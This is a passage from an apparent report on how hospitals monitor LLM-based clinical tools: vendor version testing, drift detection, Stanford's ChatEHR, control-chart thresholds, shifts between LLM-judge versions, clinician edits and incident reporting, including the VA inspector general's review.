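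Clinicians' time is more likely to be the obstacle than computing costs. Scout's model fees averaged $0.25 per task in the month to 23 September 2026, so 1,000 extra runs would cost about $250, though a vendor might charge more. But at the pace estimated in the previous section, two clinicians would need about 4,800 hours to check both sets of 1,000 summaries, so an LLM judge would have to pick out the pairs with important differences.

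A hospital that buys its tools can do none of this without the vendor's help. It would need the vendor to:

- run both versions at the same time, which is possible only while the provider still offers the old model;
- give each version a fixed identifier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models through a public website that didn't provide one, and its researchers could track versions only roughly, by the displayed name and the time;
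- send the new version live records, using its own prompt and retrieval software, because an update may change those as well;
- store both outputs with their inputs, times and settings, and let the hospital export them;
- stop the hidden version from writing to the record, sending messages or placing orders.

The vendor could do all this without revealing its prompt. If the new model comes from a different provider, the privacy agreements must be in place before the trial starts, because the hidden version processes real patients' data.

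The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract covers only part of the list. Its test environment lets staff rerun stored cases, but the contract doesn't require a live feed of records or a period in which both versions run. The 30 days' notice is also short, since a hospital with 50 discharges a day would need 20 of those days just to collect 1,000 pairs of summaries.

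## Drift and routine monitoring

A tool's test results can change after launch for several unrelated reasons, and hospitals tend to call all of them drift. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* uses the term for the effects of changes in patients, clinical practice, coding, equipment and workflow. That list fits a risk score, whose model stays fixed until someone retrains it. A product built on a language model can also drift because its supplier has changed it. A check that detects one kind of drift can miss the others.

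### Four kinds of drift and their signals

Sometimes the patients or their records change. A hospital opens a stroke unit, say, or its nurses start using a new type of note, and the model receives different text. A program can detect this without anyone reading a summary, by tracking the length of the charts, the patients' ages and the types of note. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category before and after:

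PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that short, medium and long charts used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of discharges and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%:

PSI = (−0.2 × ln 0.6) + (0 × ln 1) + (0.2 × ln 2) ≈ 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives 0.25 as an example alert threshold. At that threshold, this hospital would get no alert even though its share of long charts had doubled. The change might cause many more omissions in a tool that can take in only a limited amount of text, but make no difference to another tool. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate statistical tests for changed data and worse performance.

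Medical practice can change while the notes look much the same. Suppose a new guideline makes kidney function an essential part of the discharge summary for anyone taking a certain drug. The tool still leaves it out, so doctors start adding it. Their corrections to drafts they would once have accepted signal the change. Rerunning the reference set could be falsely reassuring, because clinicians agreed on its answers under the old guideline and the tool would score as well as before.

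Staff can also change how they use a tool. They may try it on more complicated patients or check its drafts less carefully. Shah and colleagues warn that checking may weaken as people get used to AI-generated text, and suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. Weaker checking could let more errors into signed notes even if the drafts are as good as before.

Finally, someone may change the model or its prompt, retrieval or settings. The clearest sign is a different answer to the same stored case. In live use, draft length or response time may also jump on a particular day, but a new group of patients could cause that too.

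| What changed | Where it shows | What may still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or records | Length, type and mix of the notes that reach the model | Scores on stored cases |
| Medical practice | Clinicians reject drafts they once accepted | Input statistics, and scores against the old agreed answers |
| Use by staff | Usage logs, and how often people open the sources | Error rate in the drafts |
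| Model, prompt, retrieval or settings | New output from the same stored cases | Input statistics |

A hospital that notices more errors can begin by rerunning its stored cases. If the tool does clearly worse on them than before, the product has probably changed. If it does as well as before, the hospital should look for changes in its patients, guidelines and staff.

Few hospitals seem to work this way. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of people who run medical AI, found that most institutions monitored it ad hoc. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, so the first rule was to check each tool at least once a year. On that schedule, a model could get worse and go unchecked for ten months. El Arab and colleagues also found little direct evidence about monitoring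 in live use, so the best guide is a hospital that has published its own figures.

### How Stanford monitors ChatEHR

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide Stanford Health Care's monitoring into three parts:

- **System integrity** is whether the software runs. Staff watch for downtime and errors, and for changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT that disrupt the tool.
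- **Performance** is whether the output stays accurate as medical care, and therefore the input, changes.
- **Impact** is whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

A monitoring plan lists what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if they change and what that person should do. Without a named person and a set response, staff could see an error rate rise and nobody would be required to act.

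Each part can look fine while another gets worse. If a new model answered promptly but left out more diagnoses, measures of system integrity would show no problem. The impact figures might also look fine, because doctors could still be saving time. The hospital would have to check the text itself to find the omissions.

Stanford applies the framework to ChatEHR, which includes a chat window and seven automations that each do a fixed task. The automations are easier to monitor than the chat window. Software logs the response time and any error code for each request. Staff occasionally fetch the records of some patients in the reference set again and compare them with the stored copies, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how clinicians write their notes. Clinicians also say whether they agree with an automation's output. The team adds their verdicts to the reference set, which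 helps keep its answers up to date for the reruns whenever a provider updates or retires a model.

One automation flags inpatients who might be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions, a measure of performance, was 81% positive. As a measure of impact, 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred for inpatient hospice. Both figures cover only flagged patients, so neither would change if the automation started to miss people. Some automations have no performance figure because Stanford launched them before it collected feedback consistently.

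The chat window is the harder part to monitor. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025, and 1,075 people had trained and become routine users by the time Shah and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper reports more than 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but that is probably the number of responses. It defines a session as a conversation, and it counts 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses over almost the same period.

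To monitor system integrity, the team tracks speed, errors and the types of data people use. Most answers arrived in under 20 seconds, including the time to assemble the patient's record. Answers based on the largest records took up to 50 seconds.

To monitor performance, the team sampled 10% of the conversations, which contained 2,387 responses, including 719 summaries. They checked the summaries with a program adapted from VeriFact, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. This is the source of the average mentioned earlier, 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. On average, 1.60 of these contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

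If the sample is typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in those three months, containing roughly 16,500 unsupported claims. Many may have been trivial. Most of the errors staff reviewed from the pilot involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done something, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. A wrong date can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it refers to. The grading model also rated the possible harm from each summary on a five-point scale, but the published results include only the counts, not the harm ratings or how often clinicians agreed with the program. Like VeriFact, the program can't find omissions.

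The safest reading is that quality held steady when the tool went from 150 selected users to more than a thousand. The pilot average of 2.49 was slightly worse, but chance alone could explain the difference. If unsupported claims occurred independently at a steady rate, samples of 447 and 719 summaries would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven. Claims probably cluster in difficult charts, which would make such a difference even more likely.

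Only about 5% of users, around 54 people, gave feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two-thirds of the feedback was positive, but the share varied widely by task. It was 95.6% for identifying what was keeping a patient in hospital and 72.6% for summarising a patient's history. The team could use these differences to decide where to look first, but not to estimate an error rate, because people who click may differ from those who don't, and users can only report errors they notice. Griot and colleagues saw feedback on their Brussels assistant fall when it went from a pilot of 28 physicians to more than 1,000 users, and concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

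The impact figures are the weakest. About 100 people a day used the chat window, making around three queries each. Shah and colleagues assume that each query saves ten minutes, which nobody measured. That would save 50 hours a day or, at $120 an hour, about $2.2 million a year. If each query saved only two minutes, the benefit would be about $440,000 a year. That is still far more than the $20,000 a year Stanford pays for the models, although building the tool also took a lot of staff time.

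Use has since grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. A one-tenth sample of those sessions would be 15,000 conversations, so the automated grading is now essential.

### What a buyer can see

Stanford can monitor ChatEHR this closely because it built the platform itself and keeps the logs. A hospital that buys a finished product may not even have a record of the drafts doctors discarded.

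Some monitoring is possible from outside the product. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a platform for monitoring other companies' radiology AI at two NHS sites. The platform tracks the input data, the output values and how often staff agree with the software, while patient data stay at each site. The test used a simulated clinical environment, so it showed that such monitoring is feasible but not yet that it prevents harm. A hospital could collect much the same information for a discharge summary tool if the product stored its drafts, since the source notes and signed summaries are already in the record.

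Falling agreement between doctors and the tool could mean that the tool has got worse or that practice has changed. Agreement may rise because the tool has improved or because doctors have stopped checking it. FAMOS treats agreement over time as a possible sign of automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a dashboard for all its AI tools, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). "Algorithmovigilance" is modelled on pharmacovigilance, which means watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale. Salwei, Davis and colleagues held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical staff, then interviewed eight people about a working version (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025). They found that the people who must act on a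 problem are spread across the health system and need different views of the same data.

In VAMOS, staff set acceptable limits for measures such as accuracy, fairness and drift. If a tool goes outside them, staff can investigate, correct it or pause it. Peter Embi, who leads the work, calls it "a 1.0 version" in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Vanderbilt has made the software open source and is forming a network of health systems to use it. Those listed include UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham. Embi hopes hospitals will be able to warn each other about problems. For example, a hospital with more Hispanic patients might be the first to notice a problem that affects them.

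Embi's example of a model on the dashboard was Cornelius, which predicts patient readmissions. The hospital knows within weeks which patients came back, so it can calculate the model's accuracy automatically. For summaries, someone has to grade the output before a dashboard can display an error rate.

UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* page describes how the health system chose measures for monitoring its AI scribe. A panel of clinicians, researchers and AI staff rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility went forward. This is a sensible way to start, but it can exclude an important measure because the data are too hard to collect. The number of omissions in a note would be a likely example, since finding them means comparing the note with a recording of the visit.

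### When to raise the alarm

Once a hospital has measured a model's error rate, it has to decide how large a rise should prompt action. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, leave such thresholds to fields like statistical quality control. The basic method in that field is the control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s to distinguish real faults from random variation.

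Suppose that 2% of a tool's notes normally contain a serious error and that clinicians check a random 100 each week. Even if the tool never changes, they will find no errors in some weeks and four in others. The standard deviation measures the typical size of this variation:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

Control charts usually put the alarm limit three standard deviations above normal:

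2% + (3 × 1.4%) = 6.2%

With 100 notes, it takes seven errors to trigger an alarm. Chance alone produces seven or more in about 0.4% of weeks, so the hospital would get a false alarm roughly every five years.

Suppose the true error rate doubles to 4%. The clinicians will find an average of four errors a week, well below the limit. They will find seven or more in only about 11% of weeks, so the alarm will take more than nine weeks on average to go off. If the tool writes 1,000 notes a week, doctors will have received nearly 190 extra drafts with a serious error by then.

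| Notes checked each week | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm in any week after errors double | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2% | 11% | 9 weeks |
| 300 | 4.4% | 32% | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 85% | just over 1 week |

If the hospital lowered the limit to two standard deviations, five errors would trigger an alarm, and the chart would detect the doubling in 37% of weeks. But it would also raise a false alarm about one week in 20, and staff who investigate several false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously. The hospital could instead combine the results from ten weeks, which would give it the statistical power of a 1,000-note sample but delay the answer.

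A problem that affects only some patients is even harder to detect, a point also made in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades. If ten of the 100 notes are about children, and the error rate for those notes rises from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises only to 2.8%. The chart would then raise an alarm in about 2% of weeks.

All this assumes that clinicians have time to read the notes. At the pace estimated earlier, checking 1,000 summaries a week fact by fact would take 60 people working full time.

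### Monitoring shared capabilities

Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor each capability of a language model, such as summarising, translating or extracting data, instead of each task separately. Hospitals would combine results across tools to get more information from the same effort.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that older software, such as a sepsis score, inevitably gets worse as patients change. Developers train the score for one task on a limited group of patients, and it always fits those patients a little too closely, so it makes sense to watch each score for decline. Language models learned from very large collections of general text, and most hospital tasks are unlike anything in their training. They conclude that hospitals therefore can't assume a language model has declined merely because their patients have changed. However, a weakness in summarising could affect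 every tool that relies on summarising.

The paper describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model in three tools, which write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of these omissions, it finds that they happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes all three tools. The paper is a proposal and presents no data.

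The premise about patients is correct as far as it goes. A general-purpose model has no original hospital population to drift away from. But its results can still get worse when the patients change, because it may do better with some than with others. Say a scribe makes serious errors in 2% of adults' notes and 6% of children's, and children go from 10% to 30% of visits:

before: (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 6%) = 2.4%

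after: (0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 6%) = 3.2%

The overall error rate has risen by a third, although the model and its error rate for each group are unchanged. Such differences between groups are realistic, since the emergency department study described earlier found that an AI scribe did worse with children than with adults. The performance of the rest of the product can also depend on the patients. The chart-summary tool that Kahl and colleagues tested had little room for notes, so it would have left out more if patients had arrived with longer histories.

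Kellogg and colleagues accept much of this. They expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and their plan includes monitoring changes in the input for every capability. They therefore disagree with traditional monitoring less than it first appears. A hospital should stop expecting steady decline but keep tracking who its patients are.

A hospital that uses several tools would do best to keep both a combined control chart and a separate chart for each tool. For example, three summary tools might each have a 2% error rate and 100 checked notes a week. If a shared fault doubles the error rate in all three, a combined chart of all 300 notes raises an alarm in about 32% of weeks. Three separate charts raise at least one alarm in 29% of weeks, but they produce about four times as many false alarms. If the error rate doubles in only one tool,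 that tool's own chart has an 11% chance of raising an alarm each week, while the combined chart has only about a 3% chance.

Kellogg and colleagues would group monitoring results by the model inside each product. Much of the benefit is in diagnosis, because someone who sees omissions in three tools at once has good reason to suspect the model they share. The hospital has to know which model each product uses, and the paper points out that hospitals may not know when a vendor updates one. Kellogg and colleagues would also monitor the riskiest uses separately, such as treatment recommendations that no human reviews. They suggest that small hospitals begin with basic safety checks and a simple manual review of sampled summaries.

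### When the judge changes

For most other monitoring they recommend that automated checks, including LLM judges, screen a large number of outputs and that people read the ones they flag. The human step matters a great deal. Imagine a judge that catches 80% of notes with a serious error and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

flagged at a 2% error rate: (0.8 × 2%) + (0.05 × 98%) = 6.5%

flagged at a 4% error rate: (0.8 × 4%) + (0.05 × 96%) = 8.0%

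The number of bad notes has doubled, but the number of flags has gone up by less than a quarter, because most flags are false. A control chart of the judge's flags on 1,000 notes a week would raise an alarm in only about 16% of weeks. If clinicians read the 65 to 80 flagged notes and the chart includes only the errors they confirm, it would raise an alarm in about 79% of weeks.

These calculations also assume that the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested that assumption using the grades that twelve language models gave to essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, including successive versions of Claude Sonnet. In every pair, the newer model was harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points. A school that changed judges between two years could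 have mistaken that difference for a change in its pupils' writing.

One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable during the study when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. A hospital can lose its judge in the same way, and it then has to continue its chart with a different judge.

Grading essays is more subjective than checking whether a record supports a claim, so judges of clinical facts may shift less. Sunkavalli also reached all the models through one cloud platform and couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that ran them. Still, clinical grading depends on how close a paraphrase must be to count as supported, and a new version of the judge could easily be stricter. Stanford can compare its 2.49 and 2.33 unsupported claims because it used the same grading method both times. If the count rose to 3.0 under a new judge, the team could not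 tell from that number alone whether ChatEHR had got worse.

The remedy is to have each new judge grade a fixed set of old texts. In the essay study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest shift took about 100. So few were enough because both versions graded the same essays, so differences between essays didn't affect the comparison. Sunkavalli also used essays with human marks to adjust the scores, which almost eliminated the false decline of 133 points.

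To test a new judge, a hospital needs to store finished summaries along with clinicians' grades. Its ordinary reference set isn't enough by itself, because the tool writes new summaries each time staff rerun it, so a change in the score could come from either the tool or the judge. If the summaries stay the same, any change must come from the judge. Twenty typical summaries might not contain any serious errors, so the hospital should include plenty that do. Otherwise it would learn whether the new judge grades more harshly on average, but not whether the judge still detects a missing diagnosis.

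## Clinician correction and incident reports

Hospital staff who monitor a tool usually read only a sample of its drafts. The clinician who signs a draft should read all of it, so hospitals rely on that clinician to correct most errors and on other staff to report the ones that get through. Both safeguards work only if someone notices the error.

### What edits can reveal

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor measured how much of each draft remained in the signed note, and Taylor and colleagues obtained the figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Signing a draft unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because the physicians had no complaints about 68% of the drafts they graded. But if serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the graded drafts, about eight went into the record uncorrected. The true number may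 be lower, since doctors probably leave alone the drafts that look best.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of untouched and heavily edited notes to catch changes in how carefully physicians check them. These trends would be hard to interpret because physicians edit so differently. At UC Davis, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that editing varied more between clinicians than between specialties. If a few heavy editors were away, the hospital's average would fall even if everyone else checked as carefully as before.

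Most edits also have little to do with safety. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revising AI-written answers to patients' questions deleted redundant detail more often (63 times) than they corrected wrong or ambiguous content (27). In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added about 18,000 words to 248 AI-drafted notes and deleted about 2,300. Some additions may have been facts that the scribe missed, and others may have been findings that nobody had said aloud.

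Serious errors barely affect the total. Suppose that drafts average 200 words, doctors change 18 of those words (9%), and correcting a serious error takes five words. If serious errors double from 5% to 10% of drafts and doctors catch every one:

extra editing = 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 words per draft

new edit rate = 18.25 ÷ 200 = 9.1%

A rise in the edit rate from 9% to 9.1% would probably go unnoticed. A hospital that stores its drafts could learn more by using an LLM judge to find the edits that change a drug, dose, diagnosis or follow-up plan, and counting only those.

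A count of clinicians' corrections would miss every error they overlooked. Included Health, a telehealth company that built its own scribe, scores the scribe's drafts by comparing them with the signed notes. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) calls the signed notes "ground truth" because clinicians have to review each one thoroughly. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose, it counts as agreement and improves the scribe's score.

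Doctors can also reject a draft completely. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the replies that AI drafted for them, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for ten months. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its prompts. The share of drafts used can therefore reflect a change in the product, although some of the rise may have come from staff getting used to the tool. It would probably not reveal a rare but dangerous omission, and the log of an ignored draft doesn't show whether the doctor found it wrong, too long or unnecessary.

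### How many errors get past review

*Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients unsafe to send without editing. GPT-4 is an older model, but the finding gives an idea of what reviewers may have to catch.

Checking notes can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, cites research in which people checking notes from speech recognition software cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas speech recognition errors often turn a sentence into nonsense.

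Doctors seem to read the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of live use in which physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading messages. In the published examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. It is less certain that such changes make the text safer. Google's experimental system g-AMIE interviews patients and drafts a note for a supervising physician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), which used simulated patients, supervisors thought they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. That figure includes notes by human clinicians. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans.

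Planting errors is the most direct way to measure what reviewers miss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image looked, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

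A hospital can't use these figures to predict how many errors its own doctors will miss, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and judging an image is different from checking a summary against a chart. The experiment is still worrying, because a tool that works well at first and then gets worse would put doctors in much the same position.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners that included 141 scribe users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. Some 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. A survey can't show whether those who corrected little had better drafts or checked less.

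*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe in 14 US emergency departments. Median editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. So these clinicians weren't rushing through the drafts, but the study didn't assess accuracy. About a year after the full rollout, 77% of active users were using the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. The published editing times stop well before then, so they don't show whether clinicians check less carefully as they come to depend on it.

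### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

The largest study of what clinicians do with a language model's mistakes comes from Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic group that later ran the silent comparison of AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians opened by pressing a button. The tool sent the visit's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 clinics between July and September 2024.

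The reviewers found hallucinations in 3.4% of the responses. In one, the tool expanded "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 visits (7.8%). The reviewers considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Inappropriate medication was the most frequent problem. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. Clinicians didn't act on the other 48.

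Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 917 visits, or 62%. Because they had written the notes themselves, leaving a note unchanged usually meant setting the tool's advice aside, whereas leaving an AI scribe's draft unchanged means accepting the AI's text. The original notes contained a safety concern in 547 visits, far more than the number in which the tool introduced one. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had offered helpful guidance.

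Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap could be due to inertia, so it does not show that bad advice is more persuasive. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, many turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's note. Harmful advice of that kind reaches the final note if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice requires a change. Judgments about harm also varied, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases.

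Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had led to an adverse outcome for a patient. A system for reporting injuries would therefore have recorded nothing, even though 67 harmful recommendations had passed a clinician's review.

### Corrected errors, near misses and incidents

Whether anyone learns of a model's error, such as the wrong dose of a blood thinner in a discharge summary, depends largely on how far the error gets before someone catches it.

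| Event | What happens | What the hospital is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | The doctor fixes the dose before signing | Nothing, unless the product keeps the draft and someone compares it with the signed text |
| Near miss | The doctor signs the summary, but a pharmacist questions the dose before the patient takes it | A report of a medication error, if the pharmacist files one |
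| Incident | The patient takes the wrong dose, with or without harm | A report or complaint, more likely if the harm is obvious |

The boundary between the first two is blurred. Many reporting systems invite staff to report any error that could have caused harm, which would include the dose the doctor corrected. Staff could not keep this up. If the 31 physicians at UC Davis had reported each of the estimated 400 drafts with a serious error in their two-month pilot, they would have filed an average of six or seven reports each per month about mistakes they had already corrected. Only 5% of ChatEHR users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which suggests that people seldom give even quick feedback.

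Near misses and incidents are more likely to be reported, but the reports may not mention the AI's part in them. Suppose a pharmacist sees a wrong dose in a summary with a doctor's name on it. Unless the record marks the text as AI-generated, she has no reason to mention a language model, and her report is grouped with those of other medication errors.

US hospitals can also send reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects them from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Participation is voluntary, and federal law keeps the reports confidential and largely out of lawsuits, so staff can be frank. Pooling reports could help with rare errors. Three hospitals that each saw one missing follow-up plan might discover that they use the same tool, but only if all three reports name it.

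The FDA's reporting rules apply to software that is legally a medical device. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so a pharmacist who catches a wrong dose in time has no duty to tell the FDA. For a tool that isn't a device, the hospital depends on whatever incident disclosure its contract requires.

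### The Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration, the healthcare arm of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has a large, well-established reporting system. Its staff may use two general chat tools with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician gives the tool clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. In October 2025 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, began reviewing this use.

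In a January 2026 memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the VA Office of Inspector General warned before completing its review that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. An informal collaboration between two small teams, one with only three staff, was leading AI work in VA healthcare. The teams had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety.

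The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June and found that VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools. Interest was high, with nearly 11,000 active users on one internal discussion site in 90 days. Staff had also shared 135 prompts through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. Nobody centrally selected or tested the prompts.

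**Risk classification.** Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's health, among other things. VA put an ambient scribe it was piloting in this category, so the scribe needed testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. As with the risk tiers at Advocate, the classification determined which safeguards applied. VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe.

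VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a note about a patient's visit. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

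VHA staff report errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the US military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

The form's list of causes had no option for AI. In 2025, the National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add one, but it had not received a decision. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role. VA also had no way to find the records that staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them.

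The empty search isn't evidence that the tools were safe. The inspectors cite research that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. With so much clinical use, the tools almost certainly made some errors. The report also doesn't list its search terms, so the search might have missed an event described only as a problem with "Copilot".

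**Recommendations and response.** The inspectors recommended that VHA:

- define which clinical uses of general chat tools it permits, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
- consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools;
- include AI in its existing patient safety programs and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

VHA agreed with the last two recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, and VA OIG listed all three as open when it published the report. Some work had already begun after the January memo. The patient safety center now has a representative on VHA's AI assessment subcommittee. It plans to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system and to teach staff to report AI-related events and consider AI when they investigate the causes of an error.

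A new category will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. VHA promises "transparency mechanisms" in its plan but doesn't say whether they include a label on AI-written notes. It also calls for penalties for inappropriate use, which could deter reports from the people who know most about an error. A clinician who got a dangerous answer after pasting a chart into the wrong tool would have to report her own misuse. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, which would avoid this problem.

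### Tracing a report to a model version

If an incident report contains only "AI error", the hospital learns that a tool was involved. To find out whether an update caused the error, an investigator also needs the input, the output, the model version and the time.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog that would save these details automatically. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields, four of which hold most of what the investigator needs.

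| Needed | MedLog field | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inputs | The patient's chart will have grown since the draft, so a rerun on today's chart may not reproduce the error |
| Output | Outputs | The signed note may contain the doctor's changes, so it can't show who introduced the error |
| Model version | Model instance | It identifies the other drafts that may have the same fault |
| Time | Header | It shows which notes existed at that moment and whether the error came before or after an update |

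The other fields identify the user and the patient, store intermediate material such as the documents the software retrieved, and hold outcomes and user feedback, which can be added later. The software opens the record as soon as the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails to answer. For a purchased tool, the recorded input should include the vendor's system prompt as well as the patient's notes.

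The original output is especially important because a language model may not repeat its mistake. One of MedLog's four pilots, at UC San Diego, logged a language model that answered questions about patients' charts for a national measure of sepsis care. The software asked each question several times, and overall, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time. But for 36.6% of patients, the model gave conflicting answers about whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital. An investigator who reran the question once and got the right answer might wrongly dismiss a report of an error.

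A log also shows how many drafts each version produced, which incident reports do not. Suppose that staff report three missing follow-up plans in a week, and all three came from a new version. If that version produced 95% of the week's drafts and was no worse than the old one, there would still be an 86% chance that all three came from it (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86). If it produced only half of the drafts, the chance would be 12.5%, and the hospital would have more reason to suspect the update.

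Another pilot, in an intensive care unit in Bern, shows how logs and staff reports can complement each other. The unit used BEACON, an older kind of predictive program that warns of circulatory or respiratory failure. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. As a patient's last blood test got older, BEACON's average estimate of the risk of circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Staff would have had no reason to report a falling score, because it looks reassuring.

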